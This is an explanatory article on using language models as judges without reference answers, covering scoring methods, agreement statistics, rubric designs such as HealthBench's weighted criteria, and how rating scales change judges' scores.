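# Scoring with a Language Model as Judge and No Reference Answer: Rubrics, Expected Scores, Biases and Calibration

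## Grading a text when there is no correct answer to compare it with

In LLM-as-a-judge, one language model (the judge) assesses a text (the candidate), usually one written by another language model. People use it for work that has no answer key, such as summaries, chat replies and stories. By 2026 it had become the dominant way to evaluate language models, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) examined 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text and found that 26 used a language model to judge correctness. Of the 61 that used an automated judge of any kind, only 14 checked its judgments against people's.

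Take a summary of a football story. In the article, Paul Merson has restarted his row with Andros Townsend, a Tottenham midfielder who came on with seven minutes left of a 0-0 draw with Burnley. In the summary, it is Merson who came on with seven minutes left. The sentence is fluent, nearly all its words come from the article, and it has the wrong man on the pitch. (The pair is an illustration from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, which introduced a well-known judging method.)

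The older way to grade such a summary automatically is to compare it with a reference answer, a text that someone accepts as correct or good. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words, or short runs of words, appear in the candidate. For example, the reference might be "Merson restarts row with Townsend over late appearance against Burnley", which has ten words. The false summary contains three of them ("Merson", "with" and "Burnley"). A good summary in different words contains only two: "The feud between Merson and Townsend has flared up again following the midfielder's brief outing in Tottenham's goalless draw." If the two names in the reference are swapped, the resulting summary gets the story backwards but still scores ten out of ten. Counting pairs of adjacent words lowers the swapped version's score to six out of nine, but it also lowers the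 good paraphrase's score to zero.

An article can have many good summaries, and the reference is only one of them, so overlap with it is weak evidence of quality. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Liu and colleagues found that three versions of the overlap metric ROUGE had an average rank correlation with the human ratings of about 0.2, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A GPT-4 judge with no reference reached 0.51.

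### Three ways to ask for a judgment

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe three forms of judging in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that are still the usual ones. In pointwise judging, the judge rates one candidate on its own; the researchers prompt it for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it gets two candidates and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided judging, it also gets a reference answer, then rates or compares.

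The methods differ a lot in how many judge calls they need when there are many systems to test. Twenty chatbots answering one question need 20 pointwise calls, but they form 190 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 190 calls, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders (a common precaution, since the order can change the verdict). Comparing every chatbot with one fixed baseline takes only about 20 calls, but the other chatbots are never compared directly with each other. A reference adds no judging calls, but somebody has to supply it. Zheng and colleagues had the judge answer the question first and then showed it that answer as the reference, which takes one extra call per question.

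A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether the winner is any good, since both candidates may be terrible. Pointwise ratings can miss small differences between two candidates, and they may shift when a newer model replaces the judge. Zheng and colleagues compared the two forms by converting GPT-4's pointwise ratings into pairwise verdicts. When both forms produced a winner, it was the same one 97% of the time. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%, so the disagreement is mostly about which candidates are too close to separate. Reference-guided judging helps when there is a right answer, as in mathematics. For a summary or a story, it risks bringing back a milder version of ROUGE's problem, because the judge may mark down a candidate that is good in a different way from the reference.

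### How a model produces a rating

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. When that text consists of instructions, an article, a summary and the words "Coherence (1-5):", most of the probability usually falls on the digits 1 to 5. For example, the model might give 0.05 to "2", 0.30 to "3", 0.45 to "4" and 0.20 to "5".

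The software then chooses one token from this distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how. At temperature 1 it draws at random with these probabilities, so the same judge scoring the same summary will print "4" a little under half the time. A temperature $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "4" rises from 0.45 to about 0.60. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, here "4", which is the modal score.

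Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some variation remains even at temperature 0. In their own runs at that setting, the reliability of 17 judges over repeated runs on two benchmarks ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect repetition. A single printed digit also discards the rest of the distribution, so a judge that gives "4" a probability of 0.45 and one that gives it 0.98 can both print "4".

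### The older approach: how probable is the text?

Token probabilities can grade a text in another way, which involves no rating at all. Instead of asking the model for an opinion, one feeds it the candidate and reads off how probable the model finds each of its tokens. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, did this with BART, a model that turns one text into another. For a candidate with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and a source text $x$, the score is

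$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where the weights $\omega_t$ are equal. In the usual version each weight is $1/m$, as *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it, so that the score is an average per token and a long text doesn't lose merely by having more tokens. A three-token candidate with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gets $(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.2 + \ln 0.1)/3$, or about −1.5. Scores closer to zero are better.

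No reference is needed if $x$ is the article, though Yuan and colleagues also defined versions that score the candidate given a reference, or the reference given the candidate. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to larger models and put an instruction before the input, for example to generate a fluent and grammatical summary. Changing the instruction is supposed to change which quality the score measures.

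Scoring a text by its probability assumes that a good text is a probable one. That is plausible for fluency but much less obviously true of accuracy or originality, since a correct but unusual name lowers the score and a cliché raises it. Incidental wording can also affect the scores. Yuan and colleagues improved the scores' correlation with human judgments on German-to-English translation by three percentage points by adding the phrase "such as" to the translated text.

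Asking a model for a rating was not at first clearly better than measuring how likely it found the text. On SummEval, Liu and colleagues report average rank correlations of 0.39 for BARTScore, 0.42 for GPTScore and 0.40 for a GPT-3.5 judge that gave ratings. A GPT-4 judge reached 0.51, so the stronger model seems to have mattered more than the change of method. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) later compared the two approaches on eight datasets, measuring likelihood by perplexity, which falls as the average token probability rises. For criteria about the quality of the writing itself, the correlation with human judgments was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompted ratings. On a set of chat replies, it was 0.19 for perplexity and 0.43 for ratings under a full rubric (written instructions on what earns each score). Likelihood is therefore a reasonable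 measure of whether prose reads well, but a poor measure of most other things people want to grade.

### Checking a judge against people

All these comparisons rest on some measure of agreement with human raters, and the common measures can give very different impressions of one judge. Suppose that people and a judge rate five summaries from 1 to 5:

| Summary | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
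| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

Percentage agreement is the share of ratings that are identical. Two of the five pairs match, so it is 40%, which looks bad. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line, and it is 0.94, which looks excellent. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks instead of ratings, and it is 0.95.

Both results are accurate, because the judge puts the summaries in nearly the right order but scores them within a narrower range than people do. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation. If a judge gave every summary exactly one point less than people did, the correlation would be 1 and the agreement 0%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's errors in grade points, and separately tests whether the judge and people agree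 on who passes.

The correlation also depends on which outputs are compared. Fu and colleagues report it at two levels. The sample-level correlation is computed across different systems' outputs for the same article, then averaged over articles, while the dataset-level correlation pools the outputs for all articles. The dataset-level correlation can be high because the judge gives lower scores to summaries of hard articles, even if it is poor at telling apart two summaries of the same article.

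Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs. In the table, eight pairs are in the same order and none are in opposite orders, while the judge ties A with B and C with D. The coefficient is 0.80 if we divide by all ten pairs and 1 if we leave out the tied pairs. A common compromise, tau-b, divides by $\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, where 10 is the number of pairs that people separate and 8 is the number that the judge separates, and gives 0.89.

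Now let the judge break its two ties, and suppose it gets A and B right and C and D wrong. Nine pairs agree, one disagrees, and the coefficient is 0.80 under every convention. The judge gives more detail than before and tau-b has dropped from 0.89 to 0.80. Liu and colleagues ran into this with GPT-4. Whole-number ratings, full of ties, had a Kendall coefficient of 0.446 and finer-grained scores 0.418, although Spearman's correlation went up, from 0.502 to 0.514. They put the Kendall result down to the ties and warn against reading it as a fair comparison. (Spearman's correlation isn't immune. In the five-summary example it falls too, from 0.95 to 0.90.)

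The last common measure corrects for luck. Suppose a summary passes with a 4 or a 5. People pass D and E, the judge passes only E, and they agree on four summaries out of five, or 80%. But people fail 60% of the summaries and the judge fails 80%, so two raters with those habits who ignored the text completely would agree on $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the judge actually fills:

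$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.55$$

In this formula, $p_o$ stands for how often the two really agree (80%), and $p_e$ for how often they would agree by luck alone (56%). A judge that failed everything would agree with people 60% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Researchers conventionally call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) traces these labels to Landis and Koch in 1977. The gap between raw agreement and kappa in the example is realistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

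On the full 1-to-5 ratings, plain kappa is 0.25, because it treats a small disagreement the same as a large one. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, and gives 0.77. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the weighted form for its one graded scale for this reason. On that scale, the judge's agreement with the combined labels of five experts was 0.84, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

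People disagree with each other too, and no fixed threshold fits every task, so a judge's agreement with people is best compared with how well people agree among themselves. The result can also depend on how agreement is measured. Of 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also reached human-level kappa.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

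In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the result that led researchers to accept language models as judges. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and coding. Each question has two turns. For example, a model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. GPT-4 judged all the pairs of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on them.

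On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These results are the source of the often repeated claim that a strong judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. The claim is correct for this experiment, but it is easy to read too much into it.

The agreement figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removes about a third of the comparisons, presumably the close ones. With ties included, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time and people agree with each other 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. Correcting for that 33% gives a kappa-like score a bit under 0.5 for both.

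GPT-4 could agree with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%) without being a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues point out that if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will therefore score above the human figure. The average also depends on which models are compared. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones, and a pool that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has many mismatched pairs. A comparison between two good models in 2026 falls near the 70% end of that range.

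Finally, the human votes record only a general preference for one answer over another. They don't separate accuracy from style, they barely measure safety, and people can prefer a wrong answer. The same study found that GPT-4 had biases and made mistakes in grading mathematics, despite its high average agreement with the human votes.

Newer judges agree with people about as often as earlier ones did. Norman and colleagues ran 21 models on MT-Bench in spring 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off or cut back where a model had it, and found agreement of 79% to 85% with kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it, because 85% agreement with a one-in-three chance baseline would still give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages leave out the comparisons that people called ties, and their kappas apparently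 include them, so close calls probably explain much of the gap here too.

Disagreement among the human voters probably limits agreement on MT-Bench more than the judges' skill does. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench, but from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. Agreement with people can be much higher than on MT-Bench when the question is narrow and the rubric is clear. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with research-integrity norms, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched the majority of three human annotators about 91% of the time, with kappas of about 0.86. However, a judge's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

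## Rubrics and rating scales

A judge told only to rate a text from 1 to 5 has to work out what to rate it on and what separates a 3 from a 4. A rubric is a set of written instructions that states what to assess and what earns each rating. There are four common kinds of rubric, and an answer that does well under one can fail under another.

### One answer under four rubrics

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the white flakes in their kettle are, whether they are dangerous and how to remove them. The chatbot replies, "The flakes are limescale, a mineral deposit that hard water leaves behind when it boils. It's harmless to drink. To remove it, fill the kettle with bleach, leave it for an hour and rinse." The reply is clear, addresses all three questions and gets two of them right. But bleach doesn't dissolve limescale and isn't safe to use in a kettle. A mild acid such as vinegar or citric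 acid would remove it.

The simplest rubric is a single overall scale, such as a rating from 1 to 5. If an answer has two good parts and one terrible part, one judge might give it a 3 as a compromise. Another could give it a 2 or a 4, and all of these scores would be consistent with the instruction.

A second kind of rubric describes each level. For example, 5 could mean correct and complete, 4 correct with something missing, 3 a minor error, 2 a major error, and 1 that following the advice could hurt someone. The reply now gets a 1, if the judge knows about the danger of bleach. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health chatbots that talk to patients, uses scales like this, with a list of failures that force a score of 1 however good the rest of the conversation is. When a conversation is too routine to test some quality, the score for that quality defaults to 4, so a chatbot tested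 mainly on routine conversations will average about 4 without having shown much ability.

The third kind has a separate scale for each criterion. The reply might get 5 for clarity, 5 for completeness and 2 for accuracy, which averages to 4. The average hides the bleach, but the separate ratings show where the problem is. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call rubrics with a single overall score "holistic" and rubrics with separately scored criteria "analytic".

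The fourth kind is a list of yes-or-no requirements that someone writes for this one question, each worth some number of points. The list might give 3 points for identifying limescale, 3 for saying that it is harmless and 4 for recommending a mild acid, and take away 8 for recommending a poisonous cleaner. The reply earns 6 of the 10 available points and loses 8, for a total of −2, which the usual scoring rule turns into 0.

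| Rubric | Result | Converted to a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| One overall scale | 3 out of 5 | 0.50 |
| A description for each level | 1 out of 5 | 0 |
| A separate scale per criterion | average of 4 out of 5 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no requirements | −2 out of 10, raised to 0 | 0 |

These ratings are illustrative, but the spread between them is realistic. Ratings can differ this much even when judges agree on what the reply contains, because the rubrics differ in how much one dangerous mistake counts against several good qualities. Under the first rubric, the judge decides this without anyone seeing it. Small changes to a rubric also matter. For example, removing the last item from the yes-or-no list would change the reply's score to 0.6.

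A rubric can also mix kinds of criteria. Autorubric, free software for building judges, accepts rubrics that combine yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories (a reply's length might be too short, about right or too long).

### G-Eval's prompt, part by part

G-Eval, the method behind the football summary in the previous section, rates one criterion at a time, each on its own scale. Its prompt, by Liu and colleagues, is a useful example because many later judges use a similar layout.

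The prompt starts with the task, which is to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. It also tells the judge to read the instructions carefully and to "keep this document open while reviewing". That wording presumably comes from instructions for human raters, since a language model has no document to keep open.

The prompt then gives the criterion. For coherence, this is a range of 1 to 5 and a definition from an older series of summarization evaluations, under which a summary should build from sentence to sentence into a coherent whole and not be "just a heap of related information". The prompt doesn't define the individual scores, so the judge still has to infer what merits a 2.

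The third part is a list of evaluation steps, which Liu and colleagues have the model write by putting the line "Evaluation Steps:" after the criterion and letting it continue. The model writes one list per criterion, and the same list goes into the prompt for every summary. For coherence, the steps were to read the article and identify its main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them and presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about the case at hand before answering. Here the steps are a general procedure, and the judge doesn't write out any reasoning about the particular summary.

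The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form to fill in. The form is headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and stops after "Coherence:", so the next thing the model produces should be a rating. (Liu and colleagues don't use that single rating as the score, but average over the ratings that the judge might have given.)

With GPT-4 as the judge, the steps slightly raised the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval, from 0.500 to 0.514. Most of the gain was in fluency, where the correlation rose from 0.403 to 0.455. It rose by less than 0.02 for each of the other three criteria.

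Steps written by a model can also change the criterion. A step that checks whether a summary covers the article's key points is closer to relevance, which SummEval rates separately, than to coherence. Another version of the steps, in the diagram that introduces G-Eval, has the judge assign a score "on a scale of 1 to 10" but lists 5 as the highest score. The same steps go into every prompt, so a mistake in them affects every rating. A person can read them in a minute before scoring begins.

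### HealthBench: criteria for each question

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses the fourth kind of rubric on a large scale. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different yes-or-no criteria, according to Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That is about ten criteria per conversation. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. The judge sees the criterion but not the weight, and only decides whether the reply meets it. Software then computes the score:

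$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator contains only the positive weights, so a reply that meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight scores 1.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example with a reply from their own medical assistant. The user has a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. They have already given factor replacement, which supplies the missing clotting protein, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping. The rubric has four criteria:

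| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The points add up to −3 and the positive weights to 25. The ratio is −0.12, so the score is 0.

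The first two criteria largely cover the same failure. The reply leaves out the call for help, so it misses 10 points on one and loses 10 on the other. If it had opened by telling the user to call the emergency team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. One sentence may well deserve that much weight in an emergency, but the person who sets the weights makes that choice, and readers of the benchmark's average score never see it. The floor at 0 also hides how bad the worst replies are, because a reply with −3 points and a much more dangerous one with −10 both count as 0 in the average.

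Negative criteria are easy to word badly. In the example, the judge has to answer "yes" to report that the reply failed to do something. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions in hospital that uses the same scoring formula, avoids this by requiring negative criteria to describe something a grader can mark as present, such as "Mentions wrong medication".

A criterion has to make sense on its own. The guidelines in *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark about pancreatic cancer, replace the note "Discuss with oncologist" with a full sentence saying the response should recommend that the user discuss the case with an oncologist. The short version leaves it unclear who should discuss what. *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, requires each criterion to test exactly one thing, to contain all the information needed to score it, and to be objective enough that most readers would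 agree on the verdict. One of its negative criteria penalises a response for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question.

A strict yes-or-no verdict also gives no credit for partial success. The haemophilia reply did recommend factor replacement and discuss dosing, but it gave no figure, so it got nothing for that criterion. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) instead gives some criteria four possible outcomes: 1 for meeting the criterion, 0.5 for meeting it partly, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One reply there met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. Under yes-or-no scoring, it would have scored 14.3 if the judge had counted the partial successes as failures, or 57.1 if it had counted them as successes.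 Yes-or-no criteria are therefore only as objective as the rule for what counts as meeting them, and a judge that is lenient about borderline cases can raise a score a lot.

### How much of the answer is in the rubric?

A question-specific list supplies some of the knowledge that a reference answer would hold, so the judge can check whether a reply contains certain things instead of working out the right answer itself. A judge that treated bleach as a good way to clean a kettle would have rated the reply highly under the first three rubrics. Under the fourth, it only has to detect that the reply recommends bleach, because the person who wrote the list has already identified this as bad advice.

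The list is still more flexible than a reference answer because it doesn't prescribe wording or order, so many different replies can get full marks. But as with a reference answer, an expert has to write one for every question, and a reply that is good in a way the expert didn't think of gets no credit for it. A criterion can also omit information the judge needs. The haemophilia criterion requires a specific dose but doesn't state the correct one, so a judge without that information may accept any number.

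Judges make a fair number of mistakes even with good criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on student answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with them on 78.0% of 819 held-out decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller language model that earlier researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%. So a rubric doesn't fully replace examples of how a particular group of graders applies it.

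Scores still depend on the judge when the criteria are yes-or-no, so a score means little unless the judge is named. Rao and Callison-Burch also graded research reports from three AI systems on 65 questions with 931 expert-written criteria. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked Google's system above OpenAI's, but the benchmark's creators, who used an older Claude model as judge, had found OpenAI's slightly ahead.

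### Keeping the judge to the rubric

A judge that rates several criteria at once may let its rating on one affect its rating on another. For example, the clear writing in the kettle reply might raise its rating for accuracy. Researchers who study human raters call this a halo effect. To limit it, Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that the judge can't base one rating on another.

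This is plausible, but Rao and Callison-Burch take it from earlier research and don't test it separately. Judging each criterion in a separate call also takes at least 48,562 calls for one pass over HealthBench, compared with 5,000 if the judge gets all the criteria for a conversation together. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own outputs slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time. Separate calls also can't remove the halo effect completely, since the judge still reads the whole text each time.

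The choice of judge probably matters more than this kind of engineering. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Autorubric's default settings with a stripped-down version on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The defaults, which include graded examples and a random order of options, raised exact agreement with the reference labels by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The judges differed from each other far more, with agreement of 60%, 51% and 19% respectively under the defaults. Each setting had only one run, so the small gains from the defaults could be noise, but the differences between judges are too large to be noise.

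A judge can also interpret the same rubric differently from one prompt to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a three-stage method called RULERS. In the first stage, a language model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, with rules about what evidence each item needs, and software locks the checklist so that every text in the task gets the same version. In the second stage, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites passages from the text as evidence. If a quality such as organisation has four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 1, the text earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75, which corresponds to a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. In the third stage, a small statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts converts these results into a final score.

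The software also checks the cited evidence against the text, so the judge can't support a rating with an invented quotation. But the judge can quote accurately and reach the wrong verdict. For example, it could quote the football summary's claim that Merson came on with seven minutes left, and then mark the summary as faithful to the article.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RULERS had a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores on student essays, compared with 0.46 for simply asking for a score. This comparison favors RULERS, because only RULERS had been fitted to the 200 human-scored texts. When Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of fitting to the simple scores, the kappa for those scores rose to 0.54, so fitting accounted for about a third of the advantage, and the rest is still a large improvement. On summaries, RULERS had a kappa of 0.40 and the fitted simple scores 0.37, a difference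 within the margin of error. With only 100 human-scored texts, RULERS did worse than the fitted simple scores on summaries. With both Llama judges, a simpler checklist method also did better on summaries than RULERS.

Hong and colleagues also removed one part at a time. Without the locked checklist, kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on essays and from 0.61 to 0.55 on short texts generated from data. Without the quoted evidence, kappa fell to 0.68 and 0.56. Each removal lowered agreement on all four datasets, which suggests that both parts help, but every drop was smaller than two standard errors. The stronger argument for quoted evidence is therefore that people can check it, since a gain in accuracy has not been proven.

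Even a detailed rubric can leave open how strictly to apply it. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six recent model configurations grade 28 discrete mathematics exams using the same rubrics under two prompts. One prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while the other told the model to give credit for valid ideas even if the presentation was imperfect. The generous prompt brought every model's scores closer to the human ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so the order of the students got worse. With 28 exams, the correlations are very uncertain, though the reduction in error across all six models is probably real. Which prompt is better depends on whether the exam is meant to award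 marks or to rank students.

### How many levels?

A scale with more levels lets a judge express smaller differences but also gives it more ways to disagree with people. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short answers to science questions with two, three or five possible labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

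This result doesn't show that judges are bad at five-point scales. The five labels in that experiment are categories, such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not steps from bad to good. The prompt also included a reference answer, so the result may not apply to judging without one. Agreement also tends to fall with more levels, even if the judge's underlying assessments are the same. In the previous section's example of five summaries, kappa rose from 0.25 on the 1-to-5 ratings to 0.55 on pass or fail only because most of the judge's small errors no longer counted.

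Errors on ordered scales seem to be mostly small. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, on 87% of Rao and Callison-Burch's full set of 100 synthetic conversations. For four criteria with ordered levels, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Naturalness even had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), although only the naturalness figure includes partial credit for near misses.

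The number of levels should depend on what people will do with the rating. If they only need to know whether a reply is safe to send, using more than two levels adds disagreement without any benefit. A pass/fail scale may not help them compare two good systems, though, because both may get the same score on nearly every question. *PatientAgentBench* uses its scale for both purposes. A rating of 3 or more is a pass, and the remaining levels distinguish between models that all pass.

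### Changing only the numbers

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of rating scale matters. A 4 on a 0-to-5 scale and an 80 on a 0-to-100 scale, for example, are the same fraction of the maximum. Six LLM judges and twelve graduate students all rated the same 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, with fractions allowed on each. Li and colleagues compared the judges' average rating of each item with the students' average using the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one side gives consistently higher ratings than the other.

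Averaged over everything, agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. This is limited evidence that 0 to 5 is better. Its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny, and when Li and colleagues reran Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst scales.

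The best scale also differed between tasks:

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench (chat replies) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

Each of these figures comes from only 25 items, so the differences could easily change with another sample. The students also rated everything again on each scale. Agreement among the six men was 0.90 on the 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales but only 0.84 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women was at least 0.92 on all three. Some of the poor result for 0 to 10 may therefore come from the students rather than the judges.

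Li and colleagues also checked, without using human ratings, whether each judge agreed with itself across the three scales, after converting all ratings to the same range. On open-ended tasks, changing the scale partly changes the judgment. The average self-agreement was 0.95 on a benchmark about toxic language but 0.74 on the open-ended MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.48 for Mistral 7B.

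In November 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, published a larger experiment with thirteen scales. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and others deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5 mini rated the same answers on every scale, and the researchers converted each rating $s$ to a 100-point scale:

$$100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

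On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The unusual scales raise the 14.2% average. On the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, 24% of ratings differed by more than 10 points, compared with about 10% on the 0-to-10 scale and 11% on the 0-to-100 scale, calculated from the counts Kim and colleagues report. Rounding alone can't explain even those differences, because rounding a 100-point rating to the nearest whole point on a 0-to-5 scale changes it by at most 10 points. Kim and colleagues don't report a repeat run on an unchanged scale, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

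On tasks that need judgment, 19.9% of ratings changed by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. The size of this gap depends on where one puts IFEval, a test of following instructions. Kim and colleagues count it as a judgment task, and 26.0% of its ratings changed by that much, the highest share of any task. But Pombal and colleagues chose IFEval for their study because a program can check its instructions. If IFEval joins the checkable group, the figures become 17.9% for judgment tasks and 14.6% for checkable ones. The judge also saw a reference answer where one was available, which probably made its ratings on the checkable tasks more stable.

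Scores move between scales at least partly because judges tend to give certain numbers. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5 mini gave the maximum 79% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common rating was 7.0, which it gave 59% of the time. The two ratings presumably reflect much the same assessment, but 7.0 converts to 80 points and 5 converts to 100. After conversion, more than 80% of ratings on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale differed by over 10 points from those on the 0-to-100 scale. An equally odd scale, from 1.3 to 2.04, led to far less disagreement because the round number the judge tends to give, 2.0, is close to the top.

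Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge, in one added sentence, to give the maximum to a perfect answer, the minimum to a completely wrong one and values in between to partly correct ones. On a set of mathematics problems with the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, 65% of ratings had differed from the 0-to-5 ones by more than 10 points, and the added sentence cut that share to 3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. The sentence acts as a very short rubric because it gives a meaning to both ends of the scale, and it works much better where "perfect" has a clear meaning. The main experiment included no descriptions of the levels, so a judge with a full rubric might be steadier than these results suggest.

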